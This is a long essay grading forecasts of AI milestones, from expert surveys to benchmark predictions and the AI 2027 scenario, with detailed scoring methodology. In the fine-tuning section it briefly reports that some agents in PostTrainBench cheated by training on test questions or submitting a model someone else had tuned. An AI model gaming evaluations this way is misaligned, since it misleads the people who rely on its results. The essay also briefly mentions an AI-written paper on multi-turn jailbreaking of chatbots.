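In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the tasks again in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the help of three judges. He compared the year AI achieved each task with the respondents' median date. By his count, the 2016 group had put six tasks too late and six too early. His table seems to show eight too early. AI achieved three of these up to a year after the median date, and the other five were overdue. Neither count leans strongly in one direction. Only Angry Birds was still undone after the date by which the 2016 respondents were 90% sure AI would achieve it.

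The 2022 respondents did far worse on the same list, even on tasks that AI could already do. For example, they forecast that AI would meet the poker task in 2027. All three judges agreed that a program called Pluribus had already met it in 2019 by beating professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion.

The simple Python task shows how much the date a milestone is met can depend on who judges it. In 2016 the median respondent gave it an even chance by 2026, and the averaged curve reached 50% in 2024. Alexander's table says AI met it in 2021, but gives the 2022 respondents' median forecast as 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the 2022 forecast at around 2027 and the 2023 forecast at 2025. The two figures for 2022 probably differ because Alexander used the median answer and 80,000 Hours used the averaged curve.

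80,000 Hours also dates the outcome differently, saying that AI may have met the condition in 2023 and definitely had by 2024. The wording leaves room for disagreement because the system is supposed to work from a description and a few examples, but a language model has been trained on many quicksort programs. A lenient judge would accept quicksort anyway, while a strict one might want an algorithm the model hasn't seen. The 2022 median of 2025 was four years too late by Alexander's verdict and perhaps only one year too late by 80,000 Hours's.

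Respondents may have assumed that a task on a list of future milestones couldn't have been completed already, and so doubted their reading of it. Alexander tests this explanation with ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the 2022 survey closed and, according to his judges, completed five more tasks. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, and they couldn't have mistaken them for trick questions, because no AI had completed them when the survey was taken.

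He suggests that people often answer with a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. If AI solves a problem in 2023, a respondent who always says "about six years" for problems that seem hard but solvable would be about one year early when asked in 2016 and five years late when asked in 2022. Across the 32 tasks, the median predicted date moved three years later in the six years between surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to meet the tasks also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2. They expected Angry Birds to be beaten first, but it was still unbeaten in mid-2023.

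### Tallies taken too early

Alexander reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none came on time or late. But no task could yet have been late in June 2023, because the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024.

The same thing happens to good forecasters. If 20 milestones are each equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten years, a forecaster who knows this will give each one a median date five years away. After two years, about four will have arrived, all before her median date. Someone who counts only those will conclude that her forecasts are far too late, because the late arrivals that would balance them haven't happened yet.

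A careful scorer fixes the list of milestones and the cutoff date in advance and scores every item, including those still open. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and four do. She scores 0.64 on each of those four and 0.04 on each of the other sixteen. Her average is 0.16, which is the score she should expect if 20% is the right probability. Levermore's score of 0.21 likewise counts all 32 tasks. Alexander's stronger evidence against the 2022 group is that it gave eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Judging that evidence also requires counting all the other tasks that the group gave a similar chance and that didn't arrive.

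### One advance, many milestones

The tasks on these lists aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten tasks a 10% chance of being achieved by some date, and five of them are. If the tasks are unrelated, the chance of five or more being achieved is about 1 in 600, and her forecasts look indefensible. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, that chance is 1 in 10, and she may just have been unlucky.

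According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT met five of the tasks at once, so much of the case against the 2022 respondents rests on one product. The 2016 score has the same weakness, because four of the six heavily penalized misses in Levermore's grading involve tasks that language models do: writing Python, answering two kinds of question, and explaining game moves. Those four misses make up almost half of the total penalty, though they all reflect one large mistake, the failure to foresee language models.

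Scoring more tasks from the same list doesn't solve this problem. It is better to report results by group, as in the table above, and to treat each group as closer to a single observation. Forecasts made in different years also help, because forecasters may make different errors in a new survey.

### Tasks nobody tried

The verdict on Angry Birds is uncertain because the forecast was about feasibility, and the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that the task was infeasible. Researchers run a competition for programs that play the game, but the best-resourced labs have little reason to spend a year on it. If one of those labs could have succeeded by the cutoff, the 80% forecast was good. Its squared error would fall from 0.64 to 0.04, and the straight-line score for all 32 tasks would improve from 0.22 to 0.20.

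Levermore deliberately counted only public achievements, so his count of ten probably misses some that labs kept private. Including those would not always improve the experts' score, and would worsen it for a task they had given a 10% chance.

Since nobody can settle these cases, it is best to calculate the score twice, once counting every undemonstrated task as "not met" and once leaving out the tasks that no well-funded team seems to have attempted. If the two scores lead to different conclusions, the data are not enough to choose between them. For new surveys, Levermore recommends asking what will have happened instead of what will be feasible.

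### Judges who have seen the forecast

Levermore judged the tasks himself, with the forecasts in front of him. Seeing that experts predicted a success may unintentionally make a judge more likely to accept a borderline one. Nothing suggests that Levermore favoured the experts in this way, and his revision made them look worse. But his verdicts matter a great deal, since reversing one on a task with a 10% forecast moves the overall score by 0.025.

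One reader argued that ChatGPT could already write a history essay that would earn high marks. Levermore wanted better evidence, so another reader had ChatGPT write a 1,200-word essay on whaling and the industrial revolution and asked a history teacher to mark it. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a British pupil aged 14 to 16 but not a high mark. Alexander counts the task as met in 2023. If Levermore had agreed, the experts' score would have been 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything. His own 90% range for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15. If all the doubtful tasks had been forecast at 10%, that range would correspond to scores from 0.14 to 0.34.

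On the other 31 tasks, Alexander's verdicts match Levermore's revised ones. This agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct than it would be if the two had worked independently. Levermore thanks Alexander in the revised version for comments on a draft, so they may have influenced each other.

Forecasters who grade themselves have an even harder time being neutral. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) gave his predictions about AI a Brier score of 0.22, which he called "slightly better than chance". He did best where he knew the area or could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts. He found some of his wording hard to judge, such as "impressive" progress, and he hadn't fully specified how to measure results on Atari games. He asked outside specialists for help, including one on Atari. His 0.22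 and the survey's 0.21 don't show whether he or the researchers forecast better, because they answered different questions and some questions are easier than others.

The best protection is several judges who see the task and the evidence but not the forecast dates. They should write down what would count as success before looking at any results, and give their verdicts separately. The scorer can then publish the score under each judge's verdicts as well as the average, so readers can see whether one disputed essay decides the outcome.

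## Which of the 2023 agent milestones have been reached

AI Impacts added seven tasks to its survey in 2023, and researchers gave the one they expected soonest an even chance of being done by 2028. By early December 2026, AI had done three of the seven and had probably done three more. It clearly could not yet do the seventh, wiring a house.

These verdicts use the survey's definition of feasibility, under which a task is feasible if a leading lab could get it working within a year. "Met" means someone has published a success that fits the item's wording. "Probably met" means a leading lab could very likely do the task, but the public record is incomplete, usually about what people did while the agent worked.

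### Websites, fine-tuning and security flaws

The payment site has the least public evidence of the six computer tasks, although respondents expected it to be among the first completed. Developers routinely build online shops with coding agents, but hardly anyone publishes the specifications, the full log and a security check, so outsiders can't tell whether a person helped. In 2026, the payment company Stripe reported that leading agents did well at adding its service to web projects, but those projects started from existing code, and the survey item requires a site built from scratch. The Remote Labor Index doesn't help either, because it leaves out back-end work.

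This milestone has probably been reached, since the survey's wording requires only one working site and sets no success rate. "Secure payment integration" is easier than it sounds, because an agent can connect the site to a payment company's ready-made card form, so the shop's own server never handles a card number. A skilled developer could build a small shop this way in a day or two. In May 2026, the best agent that METR had tested completed software tasks that take people about three hours 80% of the time, so it would presumably finish some day-long ones. A cautious shopkeeper would want stronger evidence, such as ten successes in a row without leaking customers' data.

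Fine-tuning is better documented. In *PostTrainBench*, a 2026 paper, Ben Rank and colleagues gave agents a small open language model, a benchmark, and ten hours on one graphics chip, with no advice on how to proceed. The agents found or wrote their own training data and trained the model. In one case, an OpenAI agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version.

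On average, the best agent scored 23%, compared with 51% for the official versions from the models' developers. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had tuned. But the task is still met, because the survey item requires only one honest improvement on a measure chosen beforehand.

Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to find and patch a security flaw by 2033, and AI systems did it in August 2025. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems searched copies of widely used open-source programs with no human help. They found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 real ones.

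The teams had spent about two years building these systems, so they were far from general agents acting on a one-sentence request. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows for such preparation because it covers what a lab could build. Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, but it is weaker evidence of unaided work because people reviewed every patch before sending it. The DARPA result is enough to count the milestone as met.

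### Machine-learning research

Respondents dated the item on replicating a study to 2035. The replication must meet the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an event in which people re-test published papers. Entrants check a paper's central claims and may use the original authors' code, but they have to do more than rerun it.

Agents have done parts of this job in separate tests. On CORE-Bench, an agent has to install the code behind a published paper, run it and report the results. Its Princeton maintainers declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, after a Claude model scored 95%. OpenAI's PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write all the code itself. When OpenAI released it in April 2025, the best agent earned 21% of the marks. Machine-learning PhDs earned 41% on a subset of the papers after 48 hours of work.

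Nobody seems to have published an unassisted replication that an independent reviewer judged by the challenge's standard. But the 21% came from a model that is several generations old, and the challenge is less demanding than PaperBench because it lets entrants start from the authors' code. By OpenAI's figures, somewhat under half of its agents' successes in 2026 on research tasks of four to eight hours involved no human intervention. It would be surprising if none of the leading labs could get an agent to replicate a single well-chosen paper, so this milestone has probably been reached.

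Producing an original study should be much harder, and respondents expected it seven years later, in 2042. In spring 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a leading conference. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch.

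A few months later, the start-up Intology announced that its system Zochi had written a paper accepted by the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for research on language models. The paper described a way of getting chatbots to break their rules over several turns of conversation. People drew the figures and tidied the formatting.

When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same 882 papers in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so one acceptance is weak evidence that an AI system reliably does good research. It is stronger evidence that the survey item has been met, because the item only requires a paper that "could be accepted". A strict judge would object that humans helped with the figures, but drawing figures is unlikely to be the part of research that respondents expected to take until 2042.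 This item has probably been met too.

### Wiring a house

No robot is known to have wired a new home. The closest products do small parts of the job. Hilti's Jaibot, for example, uses a digital plan of the building to drill holes in ceilings for electrical and plumbing fittings, but an operator has to move it from room to room.

The lack of a demonstration suggests that no robot can yet wire a house, because many companies are trying to build robots for physical work and any that succeeded at this task would have an obvious reason to show it. The robot would have to pull cable through walls, strip and connect wires inside small boxes, and cope with a house that differs from its plans. The forecast gives an even chance of reaching this milestone by 2040, so missing it in 2026 doesn't count against the forecast.

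### A long-unsolved mathematics problem

The last item requires the system to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems. Grace and colleagues wrote that the list might include the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2050, three years after their date for machines that outdo people at every task.

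In the autumn of 2026, AI produced several mathematical results that could settle whether this milestone has been reached. Computers have checked the central proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify line by line, so the remaining question is how much people helped.

#### Navier–Stokes

The first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that in three dimensions the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Agents reached the Navier–Stokes result 88 hours after the first of them started. Another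 model then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

The set-up is very close to the survey item, because the staff supplied a list of problems and the agents solved one. The agents used about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on this problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The survey item has no cost limit, so the expense doesn't matter.

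OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem is not a clear example of unassisted work, because it is hard to tell how much humans directed the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Two outside mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on a rival proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that his team "did not use their prompt or proofs", according to Scientific American, although OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to theirs.

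#### Hundreds of problems in October

A less famous release fits the item better. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 groups, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can subscribe to.

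Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI presented about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The solutions cover 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the solutions worthy of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for younger mathematicians. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

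The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it received, but the survey item requires just one full solution. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see what its staff told the model about the rest. The release still counts as evidence unless people gave decisive mathematical help on all 234 results, which is hard to believe because the project covered 4,000 problems and a typical success used a few hours of computing.

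A second objection is that people may have done the difficult work of telling good proofs from bad ones. Lean removes most of this worry, because a program does the sorting. About 42% of the 372 problems, or 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Even if the fully solved problems and the Lean-checked ones overlapped as little as possible, about 18 would be in both groups:

156 + 234 − 372 = 18.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the one mathematicians had in mind, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the statements in the release did. One mistranslated statement would be unsurprising, but it is much less likely that all of them were mistranslated.

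#### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

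*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's statement about his own part in the work. He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the step he found most astonishing. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, a little under six weeks.

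By his own account, Alpöge chose the line of attack after the work had begun. That choice is a large part of solving a problem like this, so the most famous result of the year does not meet the condition "without more input from humans".

An attempt in August gives some idea of how much he may have mattered. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked Claude to settle the hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new partial result. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while stating that Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Claude succeeded in November with guidance from a leading number theorist. The two attempts aren't directly comparable, because new mathematics had appeared in the meantime, including the October result from OpenAI that begins Alpöge's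 timeline, and the model may also have improved.

The proof is still some evidence of feasibility. If Claude did most of the work in six weeks with one person's guidance, a lab that spent a year trying to remove the need for that person might well succeed.

#### The smooth Poincaré conjecture

In the first days of December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, so that each could be stretched into the other, also matches it smoothly, with no kinks in the correspondence. It is a different question from the original Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem that people had solved before 2026.

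OpenAI released six papers, which it credits to the model. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a complete proof that at least one counterexample exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

People contributed a great deal to this result before the model started. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised that one of the result's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The Lean proof uses the other approach, which counts objects called monopoles.

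Published theory shouldn't count as human input, however. Mathematicians also rely on decades of other people's papers when they solve a problem, and that isn't considered help. The survey item excludes *more* input, meaning anything people supply after handing over the list. It is unclear from OpenAI's public account whether its staff supplied any, so the result probably satisfies the item, but this isn't established.

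The mathematics milestone has therefore been met, and the October release is the best evidence. Under the definition of feasibility, if a lab could do the task in October 2026 after less than a year's work, the task had become feasible by late 2025 or early 2026, roughly 24 years before the date respondents gave.

### How surprised forecasters should be

The 50% date of 2050 for the mathematics problem doesn't show how likely respondents thought it was to arrive by 2026, but their forecast for machines that do every task is a rough guide. They gave those machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the curve for the mathematics problem had a similar shape, they gave it roughly a 10% chance of arriving by now. A 10% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.81.

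In 2025, LEAP asked a looser question that also counts a Millennium Prize problem solved by people with substantial help from AI. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance of a qualifying solution by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave more than 81%, and the most sceptical quarter less than 30%.

AI substantially assisted with the Riemann hypothesis, however much Alpöge or OpenAI's staff contributed, so this question can be judged without settling their share. AI had already done at least as much for Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about a year after the experts answered.

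The median expert gave the breakthrough a 60% chance by 2040, which favored the right outcome but was well off on timing. If that expert thought it equally likely in each year until then, provided it hadn't already happened, 60% works out at about 6% a year. On the same assumption, the experts who said 81% would have given about 10% a year, and those who said 30% only about 2%. Many probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so they would have given the first year even less. Even the optimistic quarter of the panel would therefore probably have been surprised by a solution in 2026.

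Forecasters closer to the event were surprised too. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On Metaculus, the projected date for resolving the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July, and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

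Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and said anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz says its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence, since people seldom ask about such a short window unless they have heard something.

The Riemann proof then moved some forecasts sharply the other way. Within about a week, the price on a real-money market for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. A proof about prime numbers is some evidence that AI can solve the remaining problems, but it gives little information about how hard P versus NP is.

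### The pattern of errors

| Task | Even chance in 2023 survey | Strongest evidence | Human help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build payment site | By 2028 | Agents' success on similar software work | Rarely documented | Probably met |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | PostTrainBench, 2026 | None after the instructions | Met |
| Find and patch security flaw | By 2033 | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | None during the contest | Met |
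| Replicate a machine-learning study | 2035 | CORE-Bench and PaperBench, 2025 | None, but each covers part of the job | Probably met |
| Wire a house | 2040 | Robots that drill holes for fittings | An operator, and electricians for the wiring | Not met |
| Run a study and write a paper | 2042 | Zochi's accepted paper, 2025 | Figures and formatting | Probably met |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | OpenAI's October 2026 release | Choice of problems; most prompts unpublished | Met |

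Counting six early arrivals and no late ones would exaggerate the error, because no task can be late until its even-chance date has passed, and none of those dates has. A fairer test uses the four tasks with even-chance dates from 2035 onwards. Respondents gave each of them less than an even chance, and probably much less, of arriving by the end of 2026, so they expected fewer than two by then. One has arrived and two more probably have. All three depend on the same general improvement in language models, so this is closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones.

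Respondents mainly misjudged the spacing between the milestones. They expected about 22 years between the first computer tasks on the list and the mathematics problem, but all six computer tasks seem to have become feasible within two or three years of one another. Respondents apparently ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people, and few people can write a paper for a leading conference, let alone solve a mathematics problem that has been open for decades.

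How easily a computer can check the result turned out to matter more. A benchmark scores the fine-tuned model, a test confirms that a patch has closed a security hole, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. When checking is that easy, a lab can train a model on huge numbers of attempts, run thousands of agents at once and discard whatever fails. A computer can check the results of all three tasks that were clearly met. The three tasks with a verdict of "probably" still need a person to judge something, such as whether a shop is safe for customers or whether a paper is worth publishing.

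Wiring a house has almost none of these advantages. A robot can't try ten thousand ways of wiring the same kitchen, and its mistakes can start fires. The robotics tasks on the 2016 list also lagged behind the language tasks, so physical work has now been slower in two rounds of forecasts.

Solving the mathematics problem does not mean that machines able to do every task have arrived, even though the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected those machines first. In Epoch AI's tests on its own office work in late 2026, none of the six models reached the standard it expects of an employee. The surveyed researchers treated a famous proof as one of the last things AI would manage, but Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner has to deal with guests who change their minds, and no program can check whether a seating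 plan will lead to family quarrels.

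## One-year forecasts of agent benchmark scores

It will take decades to fully check the 2023 survey's dates, but one-year forecasts can be checked much sooner. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people forecast, among other things, the best scores AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

The organisers recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter, so they reached people who already followed AI closely. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents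 were more junior than the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed and expected much faster progress.

### Four tests for agents

Four of the five benchmarks test agents. In each of RE-Bench's seven machine-learning problems, the agent gets working code and has to improve it, for instance by making it run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the agent matched an expert's reference solution. For comparison, Binksmith and colleagues report that with eight hours per problem, the median specialist scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22.

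SWE-bench Verified gives the agent the code of a Python project and a user's report of a problem. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the problem is fixed.

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. In each task, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a computer program without hints about the intermediate steps. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and about 25 hours on the hardest.

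OSWorld covers everyday computer work, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of its 369 tasks, typically in about two minutes each.

| Question | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
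| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Respondents overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that labs train their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they pass the halfway mark.

The Cybench forecast missed by more, partly because the survey understated the best score so far. It gave 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which from the correct figure would have given a forecast of 72% and halved their error. Epoch AI read a few dozen written explanations of the forecasts and found that many people had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores.

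LEAP's experts have done worse on short-range forecasts. Within weeks, a new model exceeded the coding score they had forecast. A September 2025 paper by the Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three older benchmarks. AI Digest's respondents may have done better because they were unusually optimistic about AI, but their forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were still too low.

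### Compared with a forecast of no change

An error of 12.6 points on OSWorld is hard to judge by itself. One way is to compare it with the error of someone who simply predicts that the record will stay where it is:

skill = 1 − (forecast error) / (error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than predicting no change scores 0.

| Question | Forecast error | No-change error | Skill |
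|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 points | 48.1 points | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified, starting from 55% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 20 points | 47 points | 0.57 |
| Revenue | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified, starting from 71.7% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points | 0.23 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified looks good when measured from a starting point of 55% but mediocre when measured from 71.7%. The official starting point is 55% because AI Digest didn't count o3's score of 71.7%, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. But anyone who answered in January could have read about o3 and simply entered 72%. For those respondents, the higher starting point is the fairer test of what their own judgment added.

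Even a skill of 0.74 is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change is easy to beat. The questions asked for the best score so far, which can't fall, so a no-change forecast is too low if there is any progress. Predicting any rise smaller than twice the actual one beats it. On OSWorld, every forecast from 25% to 100% would have beaten it.

A slightly more refined rule is that AI will close half the gap between the current record and a perfect score each year. It would have given 62% on OSWorld, 68% on Cybench, and 78% or 86% on SWE-bench Verified, all closer to the results than the median forecasts were. On RE-Bench, where Epoch AI puts the highest possible average at about 1.82, the rule would have given 1.21 and been slightly less accurate than the respondents. The comparison favours the rule, which was chosen after the results were known. But it suggests that respondents'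 detailed knowledge of AI added little to a sensible rule of thumb. A survey organiser could test that by choosing such a rule before the forecasts come in.

Some of the results are also less certain than they appear in the table. The 1.13 on RE-Bench is an average over five of the seven problems. If the same model had averaged 0.5 on the other two, its overall score would have been 0.95, and if it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. The forecast was good either way, but an average over five problems can't show that it was accurate to within 0.03.

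Epoch AI originally reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from somewhat different tests.

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was this close by accident, since it would have missed with a different mix of people who answered before and after o3's announcement. As a group, those who answered before it were about 30 points too low, while those who answered later were about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project, the leaderboard has 138 people from before the announcement and 275 from after it.

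Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench and for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Each question had only one result, so these figures are weak evidence of whether any one person's ranges were the right width, but they suggest that respondents were most overconfident about revenue.

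### OpenAI's risk ratings and the revenue miss

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' autonomy from "low" to "medium". The rating reflects abilities such as adapting to a changing environment, resisting shutdown and self-improvement. The median respondent gave this a 65% chance, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached "medium" within months. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.12, much better than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have scored.

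On two similar questions, respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity and a 30% chance that it would raise the one for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised both. The average score over the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The autonomy rating is OpenAI's own judgment about risk, and a "medium" rating doesn't mean that a model can finish a job unaided.

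Respondents missed revenue by a larger percentage than any other question in the table. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies had reached about $6.4 billion by December. If respondents had applied the same growth to the newer figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion and reduced the error by about 40%. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

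Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, made the same mistake. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast revenue of about $17 billion by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. She had also misread the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, as asking for the year's total. She blamed this at first, but later realised it had made little difference. She was too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

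Her record runs opposite to a common view among AI researchers that models improve on tests faster than they become useful. But revenue measures adoption, and much of it comes from people who use AI as an assistant, so it could grow fivefold without agents completing any new kind of job alone.

### Early and late dates for HLMI

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. On AI Digest's scoring scale, where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.01 on the benchmarks and the late group 0.06. Epoch AI calculates that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

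The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date, because people with later dates were right about the same benchmarks. The AI Futures Project calls that inference a naive reading. Two forecasters can agree on next year's OSWorld score and still disagree by decades about how much work remains once agents have mastered it. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects progress towards HLMI to take decades, and the two disagree about how informative benchmarks are about that progress.

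Members of the AI Futures Project did well individually. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo and Larsen lost the most ground on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. They gained on Cybench, where the typical respondent was much too cautious.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

The AI Futures Project found that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, but this figure depends on how the group combined its numerical predictions. It first averaged the pace within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative than what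 AI can do.

The scenario missed most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

The grade for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon on coding tasks depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the forecasting model that matches the scenario's dates. A strict judge would use the published curve, since readers saw that one, but the corrected path is more useful for judging whether the model works.

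The group judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. This is the hardest item to measure, and a better measurement could change the grade considerably. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding about twice as fast, but his evidence ranged from 1.04 times as fast in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Research as a whole speeds up less than coding because researchers still have to wait for computing power.

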